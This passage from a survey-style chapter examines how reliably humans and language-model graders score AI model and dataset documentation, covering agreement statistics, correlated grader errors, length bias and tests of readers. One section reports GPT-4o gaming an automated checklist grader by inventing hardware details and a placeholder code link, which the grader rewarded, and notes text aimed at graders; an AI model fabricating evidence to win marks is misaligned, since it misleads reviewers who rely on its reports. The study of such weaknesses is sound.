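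The 0.90 is also narrower than it appears, because the researchers calculated agreement within each dataset, across the elements of the rubric. A high value means that two reviewers agreed about which topics the documentation covers well, not that they would agree on which of two datasets has the better documentation. The researchers also report agreement for each category of the rubric, with medians from 0.83 to 0.98, which is probably more relevant to that comparison. On the minimum standard, every dataset passed the same three elements, including a description of its purpose, and failed the same two, one of which required a measurement of its environmental footprint. Reviewers who agree on those five will look consistent on any dataset, but the five can't distinguish good documentation from bad.

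Other teams have published only their final scores, so readers can't tell how much the scorers disagreed at first. Kuehnert and colleagues scored vendors' FactSheets separately and resolved differences by discussion, and Reed and colleagues did the same for most of the tests in their STREAM comparison.

Expert panels that grade AI companies on safety raise a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, averages the grades of several outside reviewers. An average of C could come from three Cs, or from an A, a C and an F. Averaging makes the result more reliable, as the formula above shows, but readers need the individual grades to see how much the reviewers disagreed.

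In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), Winata, Anugraha and colleagues present DataRubrics, a rubric covering ten aspects of a dataset, including where the data came from, who labelled it and how its creators checked its quality. One expert annotated each of 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, and a second reviewed the annotations and corrected mistakes. The team reports no agreement statistic, and this design couldn't produce a meaningful one, because the second expert started from the first expert's answers instead of rating the papers independently.

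The researchers later re-examined 100 of the annotations using output from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. They judged 26% to be wrong, even though experts had already checked them. Many of the wrong annotations recorded labels as machine-made when people had written them. If the 100 were a random sample, the true error rate could plausibly be between 17% and 35%, but the researchers don't explain how they chose them. Choosing cases where the model and the experts disagreed would have inflated the rate.

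The re-examination wasn't an independent standard either, because the people who did it could see the model's answers. The researchers also found that automatic evaluation made similar misclassifications. If the model and an expert had made the same mistake, the re-examination could easily have missed it. The 26% is therefore better evidence that a second reviewer misses a lot than of exactly how much.

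### Why the figures don't form a ranking

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Study | Raters and material | Type of question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues, second round | 15 model cards | Yes or no, on coverage | Kappa 0.59 |
| Bhat and colleagues, third round | 15 other model cards | The three hardest questions, reworded | Kappa 0.73 |
| Yang and colleagues | Five raters, 30 dataset cards | 0 to 5 on seven aspects | Intraclass correlation 0.76, version not given |
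| Bhardwaj and colleagues, first study | Three raters, 25 datasets | Pass or fail, then three levels | Intraclass correlation 0.45 to 0.89, for the average of three |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, later study | Two raters per dataset, 30 datasets | Pass or fail, then three levels | Median intraclass correlation 0.90, for the average of two, with revisions |
| Stanford CRFM, 2023 | Two raters, 1,000 scores | Yes or no, on disclosure | 85.2%, kappa 0.67 |
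| Wan and colleagues, 2025 | Two raters, 1,300 scores | Yes or no, with stricter indicators | 89.4% |

The figures in the last column, 0.76 for Yang's students and 0.73 for Bhat's raters, don't show which group agreed more, because kappa and the intraclass correlation measure different things. The intraclass correlation also depends on the sample. Raters who look consistent on a mix of excellent and nearly empty cards would look much less consistent on 30 mediocre ones, even if their errors were the same size.

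Researchers also label agreement scores differently. Yang and colleagues cite a guideline under which 0.76 is "good", while Bhardwaj and colleagues use one under which 0.75 or above is "excellent".

A fair comparison would need several teams to apply their rubrics separately to the same documents. None of these studies did that. Until someone does, the figures are most useful within a single project, for finding which questions reviewers disagree on and whether a revision helped.

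### What raises agreement

Bhardwaj and colleagues give the most detailed record of a team trying to improve agreement. Their reviewers disagreed on 32% of ratings in a training round, 25% in the next round, 23% in the one after and 7% in the last. The team rewrote definitions and added examples between rounds, and gave reviewers a manual with instructions, a glossary and sample evaluations. Some confusions cleared up quickly. For example, reviewers had mixed up whether people can find a dataset with whether they can get access to it, and clearer definitions helped. Guidance on how to rate synthetic datasets, which nobody had "collected" in the usual sense, also helped.

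Disagreement fell to 7% in the last round, which the researchers credit to the improved rubric. That round was also the first in which reviewers could see each other's evaluations and change their own. Earlier training and rewriting had taken disagreement from 32% to 23%, so the discussion probably accounts for a good part of the much steeper final drop. Each round also used different datasets, some of which may have been easier to rate.

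Bhat's experience suggests that narrower questions help reviewers agree. A second attempt with the same team also seems to help. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, agreement rose by about four percentage points on both questions quoted above. That gain is worthwhile, but its size suggests that practice alone won't remove most disagreements.

Requiring reviewers to cite evidence should help when one of them has overlooked something. If one reviewer awards a point and names the paragraph, the other can read it and either agree or explain why it doesn't count. Stanford CRFM's scorers recorded a source and a justification for each score, and Winata and colleagues required reasons and references to specific parts of a paper. Neither team compared reviewers who had to cite evidence with reviewers who didn't. Citations are also less useful for a "no", because a reviewer can't cite a passage to show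 that information is missing.

Giving all scorers the same well-organized material may affect their agreement less than one would expect. In 2023 the Index's scorers relied on public documents, and their agreement was 85.2 percent. In 2024 they worked from reports in which companies addressed each indicator in turn, and agreement was 85.3 percent.

Reviewing this carefully takes a lot of time. Reviewers in the NeurIPS study took between 35 minutes and two hours per dataset, averaging about an hour in the later rounds. The conference's dataset track received 987 submissions in 2023. If two reviewers each spent an hour on every submission, the reviews would take 1,974 hours, or about a year of one person's full-time work, not counting training or discussion.

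### Whether agreement costs the judgement of quality

Bhat and colleagues gave up measuring quality to get ratings they could trust. Peer review offers some support for the view that everyone must do the same, because experts differ on whether work is good enough even when they read it carefully. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers. As Bhardwaj and colleagues recount, the results implied that a different committee would have chosen only about half of the same papers for the conference. A repeat in 2021 gave similar results.

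By contrast, scorers for the 2025 Transparency Index agreed more often than in either earlier edition, after Wan and colleagues replaced indicators that had rewarded vague answers with ones that required particular facts. The stricter wording may not be the only reason. The team also gave companies an example answer for each indicator, and several companies disclosed so little that many scores were obvious zeros. Still, raising the standard clearly didn't make agreement collapse.

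The Index turns a judgement of quality into a question that reviewers can answer by looking. The data-curation rubric does the same in places. To reach its standard of excellence for reliability, a paper must give outsiders a way to verify what the data represent. If a dataset consists of screen recordings of people watching videos, for example, reviewers can check whether the original videos are available without having to decide whether the documentation is "rigorous".

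The same approach would work on the two RepairSort cards. "Does the card describe its test results well?" invites argument. These questions mostly don't:

- Does the card give the number of urgent requests the model missed?
- Does it say how many urgent requests were in the test?
- Does it give separate results for at least one type of request?
- Does it identify the version?

The informative card gets four out of four and the empty card gets zero. Two reviewers would almost certainly agree on both scores, and the scores would reflect a real difference in what the housing manager can learn from each card.

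None of the studies shows that reviewers agree on every aspect of quality. Bhardwaj and colleagues combined their pass-or-fail ratings with their excellence ratings, so the 0.90 figure doesn't measure agreement on excellence alone. Yang's scale measures quality more directly, but its grades also depend heavily on coverage.

Narrow questions also leave out whether a fact matters. A RepairSort card could earn the third point by reporting its misses separately for weekday and weekend requests, while omitting the 25% miss rate for short requests. A reviewer who knows how tenants write would notice the omission. The rubric's author could add a question about short requests, but would have to know in advance that the model fails on them. For an unfamiliar model, somebody still has to judge which omissions are serious. Reviewers should score that judgement separately and record their individual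 scores before any discussion.

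## How far automated graders can be trusted

A person needs about an hour to apply a detailed rubric to one dataset's documentation. Automated graders are much cheaper. *AI Transparency Atlas* used three language models to grade the public documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3 in total. At that price, a hub could grade every card and regrade it after each update, but the scores are useful only if they measure what a careful reader would notice.

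### A grading pipeline step by step

An automated grader is usually part of a pipeline, a fixed series of steps that turns a document into a score. A careful pipeline for the RepairSort card could work like this:

1. Retrieve the text. A program collects the card and any other sources the graders may use, such as a paper. It splits long documents into passages and picks the most relevant ones for each question.
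2. Prompt a model with the rubric. Each request covers one question, such as whether the card gives an error rate, and describes what earns each score.
3. Demand quoted evidence. The model must copy the sentence that supports its score, such as "Missed 36 of 400 urgent requests (9%)". A program can then check that the sentence really is in the card.
4. Score. The model picks a level from the rubric and returns it in a format that a program can read.
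5. Repeat in shuffled order. A model may score the same text differently on a second run, and if a request contains several texts, their order can affect the scores.
6. Combine several models, by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote.

The Atlas pipeline has most of these steps. Its rubric has eight sections, which are divided into 23 topics in the paper's text but 36 in its table. For each topic, a program searches the web for passages from model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three models label what the search finds as "detailed" (specific and usable), "mentioned" (superficial or vague) or "absent", and the pipeline uses the majority label. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the total score and risk mitigation for 4%.

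These labels resemble the three-level rubric for specificity, so the pipeline could in principle detect boilerplate. A few large developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The 50 models lost the most points on tests of whether a model deceives people, 148 out of a possible 200 (4 per model).

The paper doesn't explain how many points "mentioned" earns or what happens when the three models choose three different labels. An "absent" label can also mean the search missed a document. More importantly, the team reports no comparison with human scores. The team describes the pipeline as validated on many kinds of model, but this shows only that the pipeline can process varied documentation, not that its labels are right.

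The team also surveyed 100 Hugging Face cards using the same three labels. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, 60% covered bias and fairness, and 20% covered interpretability (how far people can understand the model's inner workings). The safety and bias sections were often superficial. The paper doesn't specify whether people or models labelled these cards, so the survey can't serve as the missing human check.

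However, it contains a good argument for using language models. The team counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. A language model can recognise a topic under a name that a search for exact headings would miss.

### Three graders and two people in MetaGAI

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, compared automated graders with people. They built a benchmark of 2,541 machine-written cards for models and datasets, using each model's or dataset's paper, code repository and Hugging Face page. To check the cards' quality, they sampled 50 model cards and 50 dataset cards and prepared three versions of each: an unedited draft and two versions edited by different language models.

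Two doctoral students in language processing scored all the versions, without knowing which was which, on a scale of 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the sources, relevance, accuracy, consistency and usefulness. Three language models, given the sources, each scored the same texts three times in shuffled orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

The usefulness scale comes closest to measuring informativeness. A 1 means "vague or generic; provides no practical value", a 3 means basic information without depth, and a 5 means "rich, actionable insights supporting deployment". The bottom level describes the empty RepairSort card well, but a grader could take the word "rich" in the top level as a reason to reward length.

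The table shows how closely each grader's scores correlated with those of the two people.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Second person | 0.44 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Qwen and Llama agreed with the first person more closely than the second person did, but that doesn't make them better judges than people. If the two people were equally reliable and were judging the same thing, even a perfect grader would correlate with each of them at only about √0.44, or 0.66, because it couldn't predict their random errors. Qwen's correlation was slightly above that with one person and far below it with the other, so the two people were probably not interchangeable. The second may have scored less consistently, or the first may have rewarded features that the models also reward, but two raters are too few to tell.

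GPT-OSS is a larger model than Llama, but the correlation between its scores and the first person's was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A hub that used it as its only grader would have published nearly meaningless scores, and nobody would have known without human scores to compare them with.

The average scores show which differences the graders could detect.

| Version of the card | First person | Second person | Average of the two | Llama | Qwen | GPT-OSS |
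|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by GPT-OSS-20B | 4.48 | 3.67 | 4.07 | 4.10 | 4.30 | 3.02 |
| Edited by Mistral-3-14B | 4.36 | 3.80 | 4.08 | 4.63 | 3.99 | 2.90 |
| Unedited draft | 3.71 | 2.97 | 3.34 | 3.13 | 3.45 | 2.95 |

The paper's text gives 4.41 as the human average for the edited cards, but this appears to be the first person's average alone. The average across both people is about 4.07.

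Llama, Qwen and both human graders scored the edited cards well above the drafts. The first person and Qwen preferred one editor, while the second person and Llama preferred the other. The automated graders could therefore detect a difference of about 0.7 points, but they couldn't settle which editor was better when the people themselves disagreed. The first person also gave scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the second. Correlations don't reflect a gap like that, but it could change which cards pass at a hub with a pass mark of 4.

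The correlations combine the drafts with the edited cards, so they partly reflect how easy it was to tell the two apart. They also combine all five qualities, so we don't know how closely people and graders agreed on usefulness alone.

### Full cards with low scores

Zhang and colleagues then had ten language models write cards from papers alone. They measured completeness as the share of the reference card's filled fields that the model also filled. The three graders scored the quality of 500 cards by each model. Some pairs of results show that a fill rate can be misleading.

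| Writer | Type of card | Completeness | Average quality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Model | 73% | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| GPT-5-Mini | Model | 22% | 4.28 | 4.07 |
| Nemotron-Nano-30B | Dataset | 56% | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5-Mini | Dataset | 56% | 4.06 | 3.74 |

Zhang and colleagues' full table only partly supports their conclusion that completeness and quality are independent. Across the ten models that wrote the cards, the correlation between the two is about 0.27 for model cards but 0.80 for dataset cards, so the models that filled in more of a dataset card usually also wrote better text.

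The quality scores are also limited because the graders assessed only the fields that a model had generated. A model could therefore score well by filling in a few fields carefully and leaving out the rest, as GPT-5-Mini may have done with its model cards. The dataset cards are a fairer comparison because Nemotron and GPT-5-Mini filled in almost the same share of fields. Their usefulness scores still differed by nearly 0.9 points.

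### What averaging can repair

Suppose the empty RepairSort card deserves a 1 for usefulness, but every grader gives it about one point too many because it reads smoothly. Each score also contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the random errors are independent, averaging three graders' scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.35, and averaging nine reduces it to 0.2. But the average will still be close to 2 however many graders take part, and the smaller spread could make that wrong score more convincing.

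Graders whose errors are correlated are worth fewer independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies a standard formula for this:

effective graders = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

A group of k graders whose errors have an average correlation of c is equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c) independent graders. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent graders. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6.

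All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, which is good but much less reliable than they would be with independent errors. On a second set of sentences, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best single model 84.2%. However, a hub needs human-labelled examples to find out which model is best.

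Newer models make fewer errors but share more of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. Using models from different companies, as this test did, therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgements.

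Adding weaker models to a larger group helped a little. These three models and three of Google's Gemini models were together worth 1.9 independent graders, and their majority vote was right 90.0% of the time. Adding five weaker models raised those figures to 3.8 and 91.5%. But the original three did better on their own, at 93.3%, so graders need to be accurate as well as different from one another.

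These experiments used short texts with accepted answers, so the exact figures may not apply to model cards. They still give a reason to doubt that the three votes in the Atlas pipeline are independent.

Close agreement between automated graders can also hide a question that people would argue about. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai law essay that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, and three leading models scored 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The strict examiner gave a 1 because the candidate had left out the decisive legal provision. GPT-5.4 Pro flagged the same omission but took off much less. The examiners disagreed about how serious the omission was, which a rubric ought to settle, but someone who saw only the models' scores would have thought the essay was easy to mark.

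### Length and fluent prose

Shared errors are most harmful when authors can exploit them, and authors can easily add length and polish. The evidence on length is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers among 21 graders on one common test, but warns against assuming the same for other rubrics. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a length bias in all five of the 2026 language models it tested, along with effects from emotional tone and appeals to authority. The order of the answers, once the best-known source of bias, hardly affected these models.

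The direction of length bias can also vary between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama and two other models favoured padded answers, Claude favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A hub should therefore test its own grader, for example by doubling the length of 50 cards without adding facts and grading them again. A consistent change in the scores would indicate a bias.

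Fluency is harder to isolate, but *AdaQE-CG* contains a worrying result. Human graders preferred the students' reference cards to the machine-written ones. For dataset cards, the study's two automated graders, the small models GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave the machine-written ones higher scores.

| Usefulness of dataset cards | Two groups of people | Two automated graders |
|---|---|---|
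| Reference cards completed by students | 3.22 and 3.45 | 3.86 and 4.05 |
| Cards written by AdaQE-CG | 2.95 and 2.42 | 4.18 and 4.28 |

The graders also put the machine-written dataset cards first on the other four qualities. Both made the same choice, so averaging their scores would not have corrected it. They may have rewarded smooth, confident text, some of which the system had borrowed from similar datasets' cards. The study didn't test that explanation, and the people scored only a sample of the cards.

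The graders also gave similarly high scores to all four ways of producing a dataset card. GPT-5-nano's averages ranged from 4.23 to 4.47, while one human group's ranged from 2.35 to 3.70.

### Graders that see only the card

A grader that has only the card can score how specific and testable the card's claims are, but it needs another source to check whether they are true. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader tested on 1,100 human-labelled claims wrongly rejected 43% of the claims that the source supported when it didn't have the source, and 15% when it did. In another test, showing the grader the original article reduced false alarms from 80% to 31%. More capable graders didn't make up for a missing source, so a hub can't fix the problem by paying for a better model.

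A grader that sees only the card has to judge its accuracy by comparing it with what is typical of similar models. It may therefore mark an accurate report of a surprising weakness as wrong, which would penalize careful developers. Accuracy scores from such graders deserve little weight, and a hub would do better not to publish them.

Sources can mislead a grader too. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that graders working only from a reference answer give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits, and that averaging doesn't remove this error. Suppose RepairSort's developers add a failure that staff noticed after the paper was published. A grader that compares the card with the paper might mark the addition as unsupported and so penalise the developers for candour. A grader should be able to answer "not in the sources" as well as "correct"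 and "incorrect".

MetaGAI gave its graders the paper, the code repository and the Hugging Face page, and Atlas gave its graders whatever the search found. Much of this material comes from the developers. A grader can use it to catch a miscopied number, but comparing sources won't expose a false result that a developer repeats in a paper, a blog post and a card.

### Better marks for the same work

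In 2024, the NeurIPS conference offered authors an automated assistant for its checklist of 15 questions about matters such as limitations, computing resources and access to code. Authors answer each question and briefly justify the answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes how GPT-4 compared each answer and justification with the paper, suggested improvements and gave a mark. Only the authors saw the results. The researchers analysed 234 submissions.

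The assistant was helpful but not very discriminating. About 70% of the authors who completed surveys both before and after using it found it useful. In the 52 survey responses that described problems, authors complained of inaccuracy in 20, often because GPT-4 had overlooked something in the paper, and of excessive strictness in 14. The assistant gave every submission "needs improvement" on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half of them on 12 or more.

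The marks also varied for no obvious reason. When authors resubmitted a paper without changing an answer or its justification, the mark for that answer changed 19% of the time, although some authors may have revised the paper itself. Separately, the researchers graded the same papers several times. On the research ethics question, marks for one paper varied about as much as marks for different papers, so a single mark on that question revealed little about the paper.

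Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could cheat. They told another model, GPT-4o, to rewrite the justifications using the assistant's feedback but leave the papers unchanged. GPT-4o had three attempts at each and kept the version with the highest mark. The researchers graded that version again several times so that one lucky mark wouldn't count as success. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

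Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o described hardware that the paper didn't mention and made up a placeholder web address for a code repository. The assistant gave these answers full marks, even though it had the text of the paper. Giving a grader the source therefore doesn't ensure that it checks answers against it. A pipeline could block both kinds of fabrication by accepting only quotes from the paper and checking that links work.

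The same temptation would exist on a hub that published automated scores. The Atlas paper argues that its pipeline is harder to manipulate because three graders vote and they look for substantive detail, not just a section heading. However, invented detail can look substantive, and graders with similar weaknesses may all accept it. A current model would probably catch a placeholder link, but a developer could also use a current model to write something more convincing. Authors can also add text aimed at the grader rather than human readers, so a pipeline should never follow instructions in the material it is grading.

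### Newer tests on documents

The models that graded MetaGAI's cards are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. More recent tests have mostly used other kinds of documents, but several involve the same task of checking a text against a list of requirements.

van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, used a checklist for studies that follow groups of people over time. For each question, their pipeline found the ten most relevant passages in a paper. The grader then had to give a short reason, quote its evidence and answer yes or no. The researchers compared five models with human experts on 38 studies of post-traumatic stress, first with the original checklist and then with a revised one.

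| Grader | Kappa with the original checklist | Kappa with the revised checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| The other three models | 0.31 to 0.33 | 0.42 to 0.48 |

The graders often accepted partial reporting as complete. One question asked whether the authors gave the size of each group for every statistical model they had tried. The graders tended to find the sizes for one or two models and answer yes, whereas the experts answered no. A quotation showing that something is in a document doesn't prove that the document covers every case. The researchers split the question into one about the final model and one about all the models.

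Clearer wording probably explains much of the improvement, but the team also dropped several troublesome questions, which would have raised agreement on its own. Better agreement on individual answers didn't always produce a better ranking. After the revision, the correlation between GPT-5 mini's ranking of the 38 studies and the experts' ranking fell from 0.63 to 0.41. A hub that wants to list cards from best to worst should therefore check the order as well as the individual marks. Rankings from the questions with the highest agreement were closer to the experts', with correlations between 0.58 and 0.93.

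Other studies have found the same leniency. In *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026), Claude Sonnet judged that three medical reports met 96% of a reporting checklist, while a human evaluator put the figure at 82%. Claude accepted code that was "available upon request", but the evaluator required a public repository. One more sentence in the rubric could have prevented that disagreement. *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (2026) found a smaller gap, with GPT-5-mini scoring software documentation 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than people did. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.72.

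Automated graders do much better on some questions than on others. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 17 medical articles. The models agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting items, but less on complex questions about method. On a narrower task, a model can agree with people as well as they agree with each other. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) had a model and two people sort 88 research papers into 22 kinds of problem. Kappa was 0.62 between the two people, and 0.64 to 0.80 between the model and each person.

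The newer results suggest that a good grader can already answer narrow questions about a model card, such as whether it names the test data or states the number of errors. The results are less encouraging for questions that require judging what is missing or how much it matters, such as whether a RepairSort card without the miss rate for short requests would mislead a housing office.

### What a grading study should disclose

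Readers can judge an automated score only if they know how the grader works and how closely it agrees with human graders. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template for reporting this information, based partly on model cards and datasheets. The template has 45 questions in five groups: the context of the evaluation, the criteria, the trial phase, the final pipeline and the evidence that the scores are valid.

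A study that uses an automated grader should report the details that could change a score. It should name the model, its version and the date of use, because companies update or withdraw models without notice. It should also publish the full prompts, explain how the model's answers were turned into final scores, and list the other models and prompts tried. If a team tests 20 prompts and publishes only the one that agreed best with people, the result is likely to overstate the grader's accuracy, just as publishing the best of ten test runs is likely to overstate a model's performance.

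Chehbouni and colleagues recommend trying a grader on a small set of documents that includes both difficult cases and a random sample. For model cards, the difficult cases could include long cards with no results, short cards with good ones, and cards with a false number that the graders could find in the sources. The researchers also advise teams to revalidate a grader for each new use, since good agreement on summaries doesn't establish the same for model cards.

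The Atlas paper gives its criteria, weights and costs, and links to its code. But it doesn't name the three models in its description of the pipeline or report how often they agreed, and it has no human scores to compare with theirs. MetaGAI discloses much more, including the grading prompt and the poor result for GPT-OSS, which an average of the three graders would have hidden.

Chehbouni and colleagues drew their template from earlier research and have not yet shown that it improves grading studies. Like any template, it can also be filled in completely without being informative. One of its questions is "Have you tested your LLJ for validity?", where LLJ means a language model used as a judge. A team could answer "Yes, extensively." An informative answer would be more like this: "Two people scored 100 cards separately. The grader matched both of them on 70, was more generous than both on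 20, and gave full marks to 6 of the 10 cards in which we had planted a false number."

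## Whether better-scored documents help their readers

Close agreement between graders, human or automated, doesn't make a score valid. Even the usefulness scores that Zhang and colleagues collected record what graders thought would help, not whether readers learned anything. Researchers have to test readers to find out whether high-scoring documents help them.

### How to test readers directly

A direct test of RepairSort's card could work like this:

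1. Choose a reader and a decision, such as a housing manager deciding whether to adopt the tool.
2. Ask several managers what they would need to know, and write the questions before looking at any card. Otherwise the questions will tend to be ones the card answers.
3. Get the correct answers from the model, the test data or the developer's records. An answer key copied from the card would reward readers for believing a false figure.
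4. Assign managers at random to read an informative card, an empty card with the same headings, or no card.
5. Ask everyone the same questions and let them answer "cannot tell". Alternatively, have them choose between two tools when one is clearly better for the job.
6. Compare the groups.

The managers without a card show how much people already know or can guess. The ones with an empty card show whether the headings and general warnings have any effect by themselves. The benefit of a card is then:

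gain = share of correct answers with the card − share of correct answers without a card

To check a rubric, researchers would repeat the test with many cards and see whether higher scores go with larger gains for readers. If they don't, the rubric is measuring something other than how much a card helps. One good card and one bad card aren't enough, because even a crude rubric that counted the numbers in each card would rank the two RepairSort cards correctly.

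### Ten questions about two cards

Both RepairSort cards are 100% complete. Here are ten questions a manager might ask, and whether each card contains the answer.

| Question | Informative card | Empty card |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool read text or photographs? | Yes | Yes |
| Which version does the card describe? | Yes | No |
| How many urgent requests in 100 does it miss? | Yes | No |
| Does it miss more of the short ones? | Yes | No |
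| How many routine requests in 100 does it mark urgent? | Yes | No |
| Did the developers train it on Spanish requests? | Yes | No |
| Who decided which test requests were urgent? | Yes | No |
| May staff use it to refuse repairs? | Yes | No |
| Does it do worse for older tenants? | No | No |
| Does the licence allow another town to use it? | No | No |
| **Answerable** | **8 of 10** | **1 of 10** |

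Suppose 60 managers take the test, 20 in each group, with these invented results.

| Average per manager | No card | Empty card | Informative card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| "Cannot tell" | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The informative card raises the number of correct answers by 4.7 and the empty one by 0.4. The empty card also more than doubles the number of wrong answers, perhaps because "strong results across all categories" led some managers to guess that the tool rarely misses anything. A test that counted only correct answers would not detect this harm.

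Managers with the informative card averaged 6.7 correct answers, although the card contains eight, so they must have overlooked or misread at least 1.3 on average. Its developers could fix that with a clearer layout, but the empty card's developers would have to add facts.

### Letting a language model take the test

A language model could count how many of the questions each card answers, across thousands of cards. The tester would give it a card and the questions, and tell it to quote the sentence that answers each question or reply "not in the card". Polished prose should influence it less than it influences a grader, because it would be finding facts rather than judging quality.

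The model may have learned a lot about popular systems in training, so the tester should also ask the questions without the card. The tester can also change a number in a copy of the card. If the copy lists 52 missed requests out of 400 instead of 36, the model should answer 13 in 100 instead of 9.

Testing a document with a language model as the reader would give something closer to an upper limit on what people learn than an estimate of it. A language model can search a 200-page system card in moments, while a busy official may never reach the relevant page, or may lack the expertise to interpret it, as some government buyers told Kuehnert and colleagues. Tests with people would still be needed to find out how much of the available information readers take in.

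### Whether datasheets help engineers notice problems

One experiment compared engineers who had a datasheet with engineers who did not. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior". They all received 171 photographs, which Boyd had selected so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random.

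The engineers worked for about 25 minutes, thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal problems.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
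| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The result is encouraging but weak. Even if datasheets made no difference, groups this small would produce a gap at least as large as 7 of 11 against 4 of 12, in either direction, about 22% of the time. Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet without any encouragement, and the one who didn't was the only one who never raised a problem.

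Four of the seven engineers who spoke up unprompted were reading the datasheet at the time. One began to wonder about bias after reading which website the photographs came from, so a plain fact about a dataset's origin can prompt a concern. But the datasheet also stated that the website's users were mostly white and male, and that the people in the photographs had not necessarily consented, so some engineers may have just repeated its warnings.

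Everyone without a datasheet named a problem by the end of the interview, so they already knew about the general risks. The datasheet may have worked mainly as a reminder, and Boyd suggests that simply asking engineers about ethics could also help a lot. A third group with an empty datasheet would have helped separate the effect of the datasheet's facts from the effect of the reminder.

The facts may have mattered too. All four engineers who considered looking for a different dataset had the datasheet. One engineer without it looked at the photographs and thought they were "almost uniformly distributed", although about nine in ten showed white people. Asking the engineers factual questions about the data would have shown how common such mistakes were in each group.

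### Confidence and preference

Asking readers for their impressions of a document is easier than testing whether they can answer questions correctly, but impressions can be misleading. *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card* (Bracamonte et al., 2023) reports an experiment with non-experts. People could use a full model card to answer questions about an AI system, but they were less confident in their answers than people who read shorter versions, and they found the full card harder to understand than a short one.

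A short version also made people trust the AI less. That is bad only if the AI deserved more trust. A manager who learns that RepairSort misses a quarter of very short requests should trust it less, so a test needs to compare readers' trust with how well the system works.

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, interviewed 30 people as they used standard model cards and interactive ones, which let readers explore the documentation and try the model. They grouped the comments into themes such as understandability, scepticism and trust, and based design guidelines on them. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as showing that interactive cards support understanding better. Interviews can show what confuses readers and what they like, but establishing that readers understand better requires asking them questions with known answers.

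Opinions were less favourable in Hugging Face's *User Studies*, in which eight people, including two engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, compared three cards. Most found an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani, one of Crisan's co-authors, overwhelming, and described an ordinary card for a small text generator as concise, complete and readable. Several thought the interactive version could be an extra layer for advanced readers. Eight opinions are too few to settle which format is better, and the study didn't test what the participants had understood.

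*Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports a more recent pilot that also relied on preferences. Practitioners compared the original documentation for three language models with a reorganised version, and preferred the reorganised version for quick comprehension in 93.5% of comparisons. The researchers warn against treating this result as definitive evidence that the new version would improve people's work. Readers might also prefer a neatly organised card even if it contained nothing useful.

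### Emails written from a card and from a report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) measured what readers could do with a document. They wrote a short card and a longer report with matching content for each of two imaginary supermarket systems. One system recognises customers' faces at the checkout, and the other reads number plates in the car park. Each of the 235 participants read the card for one system and the report for the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system it described.

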